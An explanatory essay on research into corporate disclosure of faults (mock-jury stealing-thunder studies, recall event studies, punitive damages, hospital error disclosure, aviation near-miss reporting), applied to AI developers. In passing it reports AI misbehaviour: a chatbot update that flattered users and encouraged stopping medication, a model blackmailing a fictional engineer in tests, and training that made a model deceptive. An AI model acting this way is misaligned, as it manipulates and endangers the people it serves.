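Researchers in law, marketing and medicine have studied disclosure through controlled experiments and hundreds of real cases, so they can answer some questions that can't be answered from a handful of AI incidents. Most of their work concerns admissions made after something has gone wrong, as OpenAI's postmortems were. Fewer studies cover warnings about harm that hasn't happened yet, and the most relevant experiments, which used mock jurors, are heavily disputed.

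### Revealing bad news before someone else does

Trial lawyers sometimes tell the jury the worst fact about their own client before the other side can raise it. Psychologists call this "stealing thunder". Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993), in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, had 257 college students read or hear one of three versions of an assault trial. In one version damaging evidence about the defendant never came up, in another the prosecutor raised it, and in the third the defence lawyer raised it first. The evidence did less damage when the defence raised it first, apparently because the students found the lawyer more credible. A second experiment, with a civil trial, had a similar result.

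Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003), in *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited*, found that when the defence disclosed damaging evidence before opposing counsel did, mock jurors reinterpreted the evidence so that it seemed less damaging. For instance, a juror who hears from the defence about an old conviction for fighting might decide that the defendant was young and has since learned his lesson. The tactic worked even when the lawyer did nothing to play the evidence down, but it stopped working when opposing counsel told the jurors that the defence had used it on them.

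*Stealing thunder* (Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen, 2005) found that people considered an organisation more credible when it announced a crisis before journalists discovered it, and that those who found it more credible also saw the crisis as less severe. *Weathering the crisis* (Lee, 2016) found no effect on how severe people thought the crisis was. Self-disclosure did help in Lee's experiment, but mainly when participants were not explicitly aware that the company was trying to persuade them. It also helped more among people who were already attached to the brand. Results in this field vary, and Kotowski's master's thesis, *Persuasion through the Revelation of Self-Incriminating Information*, examines the inconsistencies.

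Public relations practitioners accept that "stealing thunder", or disclosing a crisis before others do, has value, but they seldom do it. *How to tell the crisis*, a study of companies that disclose their own violations, describes a well-established tension between crisis teams, who want quick and full disclosure, and lawyers, who worry about how others will use a spokesperson's words.

In its first postmortem, OpenAI could not be the first to disclose much, because users had already exposed the flattery. The second fits these experiments better, because OpenAI was the first to reveal that it had no sycophancy test and that its testers had felt uneasy. The reaction to those admissions was fairly mild, as the experiments would predict, but one case can't confirm their findings.

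Dolnik and Lee's findings may also help explain why Anthropic's warnings met such suspicion. Critics who call a disclosure marketing or fear-mongering are doing roughly what opposing counsel did in the courtroom experiment. If the result also holds for companies, one known for publicising its own models' faults may gradually get less credit for doing so, because people come to see each disclosure as part of a strategy.

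A bigger difficulty in applying this research to warnings is that it mainly compares companies that reveal a fact with companies that wait for someone else to reveal it. If a behaviour appears only in a developer's own tests, the most likely alternative to disclosure is that nobody ever finds out. This resembles the version of the assault trial in which the damaging evidence never came up, and a defence lawyer would not volunteer evidence that the prosecutor was never going to find.

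### What investors make of a recall

A product recall combines an admission with a repair. A company may recall a product after it has injured people, or to warn of a risk before anyone is hurt.

Researchers usually measure the cost with an event study, which compares the change in a company's share price after an announcement with the change expected from the market's movement. If a share normally moves in line with the market, and it falls 2% on a day when the market rises 1%, its "abnormal return" is minus 3%.

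In *Does a Firm's Product-Recall Strategy Affect Its Financial Value?*, Chen, Ganesan and Liu (2009) applied this method to American consumer-product recalls between 1996 and 2007. Proactive recalls, in which companies acted early instead of waiting for pressure, hurt share prices more than passive ones. They suggested that investors took a quick recall as a sign that the company expected heavy losses.

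Studies over longer periods are more encouraging. *Crisis Management Strategies and the Long-term Effects of Product Recalls* (Liu, Shankar and Yun, 2017) examined the immediate reaction to 280 car industry recalls between 2005 and 2015, as well as long-term returns. According to Texas A&M (2017), where Liu and Shankar did their research, starting a recall voluntarily, advertising the brand and preparing the remedy well all reduced the long-term damage to shareholders, while advertising special offers increased it.

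Both results can be right, since one analysis found that voluntary recalls lowered share prices around the announcement but raised the company's value in the long run. Investors have to guess at once how bad the defect is, and they see only later whether the company has kept its customers. But the short-term result doesn't hold everywhere. In China, share prices fell further after passive recalls than after proactive ones, and a comparison across several industries found no clear effect of recall strategy.

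None of these studies could randomly assign which companies acted early. A company may recall a product quickly because the defect is dangerous, in which case its shares would have fallen anyway. Or a well-run company may both recall products sooner and recover better, which would make voluntary recalls look more beneficial than they are.

The results would apply to AI developers only if investors treated a disclosure as news about future costs. A recall requires a carmaker to pay for parts and labour on every affected vehicle, whereas OpenAI withdrew the April update in about a day by switching users back to an older model. OpenAI also had no publicly traded shares at the time, so there was no daily share price from which to measure investors' reactions. The closest AI equivalent of a costly early recall is probably a cancelled release, because the developer gives up the revenue from a model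 it has already paid to train.

### Do juries punish companies for having studied a danger?

In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages to passengers who had suffered severe burns in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, attributes the award partly to an internal analysis in which GM had weighed the risk of burns against the cost of changing the design.

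Chrysler had a similar experience after a six-year-old boy died when the rear door of a minivan opened in a crash. The company had calculated that a better latch would cost $100,000 for tooling and 50 cents per vehicle, and had decided that the existing one posed no significant risk. The jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages. Viscusi thinks jurors in such cases compare the 50 cents with the child's death, rather than comparing the cost for all vehicles with the number of deaths the change would prevent. The trial judge cut GM's award to about $1.1 billion, and an appeals court threw out Chrysler's.

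Viscusi tested whether a company's risk analysis itself provokes jurors. He gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service an account of a car accident, varying whether the company had analysed the risk and what kind of analysis it had done. Even a sound analysis showing that a safety improvement would cost more than it was worth did not make punitive damages less likely. In one summary of the results, Viscusi says that such analyses "boost the frequency" of punitive awards, but in the published abstract he claims only that they did not reduce it.

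More surprisingly, companies that put a higher value on human life received heavier penalties. Suppose that a defect will probably kill ten people and that fixing it costs $100 million. A company that values a life at $1 million puts the benefit of the repair at $10 million, while one that uses $9 million puts it at $90 million. Neither makes the repair, but the second gives the deaths nine times as much weight and comes close to making it. Viscusi believes that jurors used the company's own figure as a starting point for the award, which would make the second company pay more.

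The psychologist Robert MacCoun was not surprised. In his reply to Viscusi, *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, he recalls the uproar when the public learned that Ford had rejected an $11 safety change to its Pinto because of a cost-benefit analysis.

Jurors may also have good reasons for their verdicts. *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* (Feigenson, 2003) discusses another of Viscusi's experiments, in which an airline declined to spend $2,000 on repairing a cargo door. One version described a 1-in-10 chance of an accident that would cause $15,000 of property damage, and another described a one-in-a-million chance of an accident that would kill 290 people and cost $1.5 billion. The expected loss was $1,500 in every version, less than the cost of the repair. Yet 84% of the mock jurors awarded punitive damages. The share was 74 to 78% when the accident damaged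 only property, and about 95% when people died.

Viscusi counts these verdicts as errors. Feigenson replies that the jurors may have thought a company should prevent a foreseeable accident unless the precaution costs far more than the risk justifies, and $2,000 is not far more than $1,500. About 30% of a sample of judges also awarded punitive damages, and 69% did so when 290 people had died. But Feigenson is troubled that jurors were harsher on a company that had competently weighed costs and benefits than on one that had refused the precaution without thinking.

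Hindsight makes prior knowledge look worse still. Feigenson describes an experiment about a railway that wanted to carry toxic herbicides along a dangerous stretch of track. A third of the participants who believed no accident had happened thought regulators should keep the line closed, while two-thirds of those who heard there had been a spill wanted to punish the railway. The two groups also received somewhat different information, so the experiment probably doesn't reliably measure the size of the effect, but many other studies have found the same bias. "Felt slightly off" will sound more like a warning to a juror who knows what the model went on to do than it did to the people at OpenAI who launched it.

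### How far to trust the mock juries

Exxon paid for most of this research programme and cited it when appealing against a $5.3 billion award over the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, notes the funding but concentrates on the methods. In one experiment from the programme, the entire trial summary appears to have been 13 sentences long, with only two giving the defendant's side. Real jurors hear witnesses, cross-examination and a defence, then deliberate together. They also award punitive damages far less often than the experiments' participants did. Feigenson cites a study of four American counties between 1985 and 1994 in which juries awarded them in 2 to 7% of civil trials that reached a verdict.

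Viscusi's *Punitive Damages: How Jurors Fail to Promote Efficiency* reports later experiments in which mock jurors again punished companies for balancing risk against cost, but the size of the award depended on how the company's analysis was presented at trial. A capable defence lawyer might therefore reduce the penalty considerably.

The mock-jury results and those on stealing thunder can both be true, because the researchers varied different things. Williams and colleagues changed who revealed a damaging fact, and jurors rewarded candour. Viscusi changed whether the company had studied the danger at all, and jurors punished companies that had. So a company can be better off admitting a danger than having someone else reveal it, and better off still if it never studied the danger.

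Of all this research, Viscusi's experiments are the closest to a developer's safety tests because they concern what a company knew before harm occurred. Their result would apply to those tests only if jurors reacted to a test result as they do to a company putting a price on human life. Anthropic's report that Claude blackmailed a fictional engineer contains no such calculation. OpenAI's decision to launch the April update despite its testers' doubts is somewhat closer to one. A memo comparing expected harm to users with expected growth would be closer still, but none has come to light.

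The carmakers had also kept their analyses to themselves. Chrysler's opponents accused it of deciding that concealing the defect would be cheaper than fixing it. Jurors might give a developer credit for publishing a risk in a system card, since that at least gives people a chance to avoid it. Viscusi's experiment cannot show whether they would, because he did not vary whether the company had published its analysis.

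Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, blames the courts' hostility toward risk analyses for GM's poor attention to safety before its 2014 recall of faulty ignition switches. That is plausible, but large companies can neglect safety for many other reasons, and one case isn't enough to tell which applied. Viscusi wants the law to protect companies' risk analyses. An equivalent rule for AI would stop plaintiffs from using the mere existence of a safety test against a developer, but would still let them challenge how the developer responded to the result.

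### Hospitals that admit their mistakes

The most encouraging evidence comes from medicine and concerns admissions made after harm. In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when its own investigation found their care at fault. It continued to defend staff when it believed the care had been reasonable.

Kachalia and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, examined claims from 1995 to 2007. After the program began, new claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits fell from 2.1 to 0.75. The median time to settle a claim dropped from 1.36 years to 0.95, and total liability costs fell by more than half. Many hospital lawyers would have expected many more claims, since some patients would never have known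 about the error without disclosure.

Because this is a before-and-after comparison at one institution, it can't prove that disclosure caused the improvement. Malpractice claims were also falling across Michigan toward the end of the period. The hospital employed its own doctors and owned its insurer, so unlike many American hospitals, it could admit fault and pay without negotiating with separate companies.

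OpenAI's postmortems resemble the Michigan programme only in part. The hospital found injured patients, explained what had happened to them, and offered money, whereas OpenAI published the same explanation for everyone and offered nothing to individual users. If the money or the personal explanation kept patients from suing, a postmortem on a website would not have the same effect.

An AI developer that wanted to copy Michigan would first have to identify the people it had harmed. It has an advantage over many manufacturers because it may still have the conversations. It could search five days of chats for messages about stopping medication and write to the users who had received dangerous encouragement. But it would have to read intimate conversations, and many users would object. Establishing what a chatbot had caused would also be much harder than establishing, say, that a nurse had given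 the wrong dose.

### How pilots report near misses

Aviation has long had a system for sharing warnings about hazards before they cause harm. In December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood an air traffic controller's clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same airport and narrowly avoided hitting the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

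The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in 1975 with a programme for reporting such incidents. Pilots were wary of it because the FAA could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976 and has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System ever since.

Pilots, controllers and mechanics can report what went wrong to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the lessons with the industry. In return, the FAA generally won't fine pilots or suspend their licences for unintentional violations they report within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or pilots who have broken the rules in the previous five years.

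Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from these reports. The number of reports is a poor measure of danger, because it rises when pilots become more willing to file them.

The system shows how to reduce the penalty for a warning, but it provides little evidence of how the public would react to one, because the public doesn't learn who made the mistake. It also mainly protects individuals. An engineer at an AI company could use something similar to report that a model had behaved dangerously in a test. The company might benefit less, because it mainly worries about lawsuits and bad publicity, and a regulator can't promise to prevent either.

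Anonymizing reports would also be harder in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, so a report about one aircraft seldom identifies its crew. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and a detailed account of how one flattered hundreds of millions of people would identify ChatGPT even without naming it. Users would also need the name to avoid a faulty model. A confidential scheme is therefore better suited to lessons that other developers can use, such as a training method that made a model deceptive, than to warnings about a product already on sale.

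### How would people judge an AI company?

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested how the public judges an AI company that discloses a fault in its model. Studies of other industries suggest conflicting answers, partly because they measure different groups' reactions. Investors estimate what a fault will cost, jurors decide who deserves punishment, and patients or customers decide whether they still trust an organisation. An AI company that discloses a fault could therefore do well with one group and badly with another.

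A direct experiment would be cheap. Researchers could write four versions of a news story about the same fault, such as a chatbot encouraging people to stop taking their medication. In two versions, the company finds the fault in a test before release. In the other two, the fault is discovered after users have followed the advice. In each pair, the company reveals the fault in one version and a journalist reveals it in the other. Participants would then rate how much they blamed and trusted the company, and whether they would use its products.

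The experiment would need a fairly large sample to test whether disclosure helps a company more after a failure than before one. About 500 people for each version, or 2,000 in all, would give it an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation (a small effect).

They should also add a fifth group that reads about the company but isn't told of any fault. Comparing that group with the people who read a voluntary warning would show what a company loses by revealing a fault that nobody else would have found.
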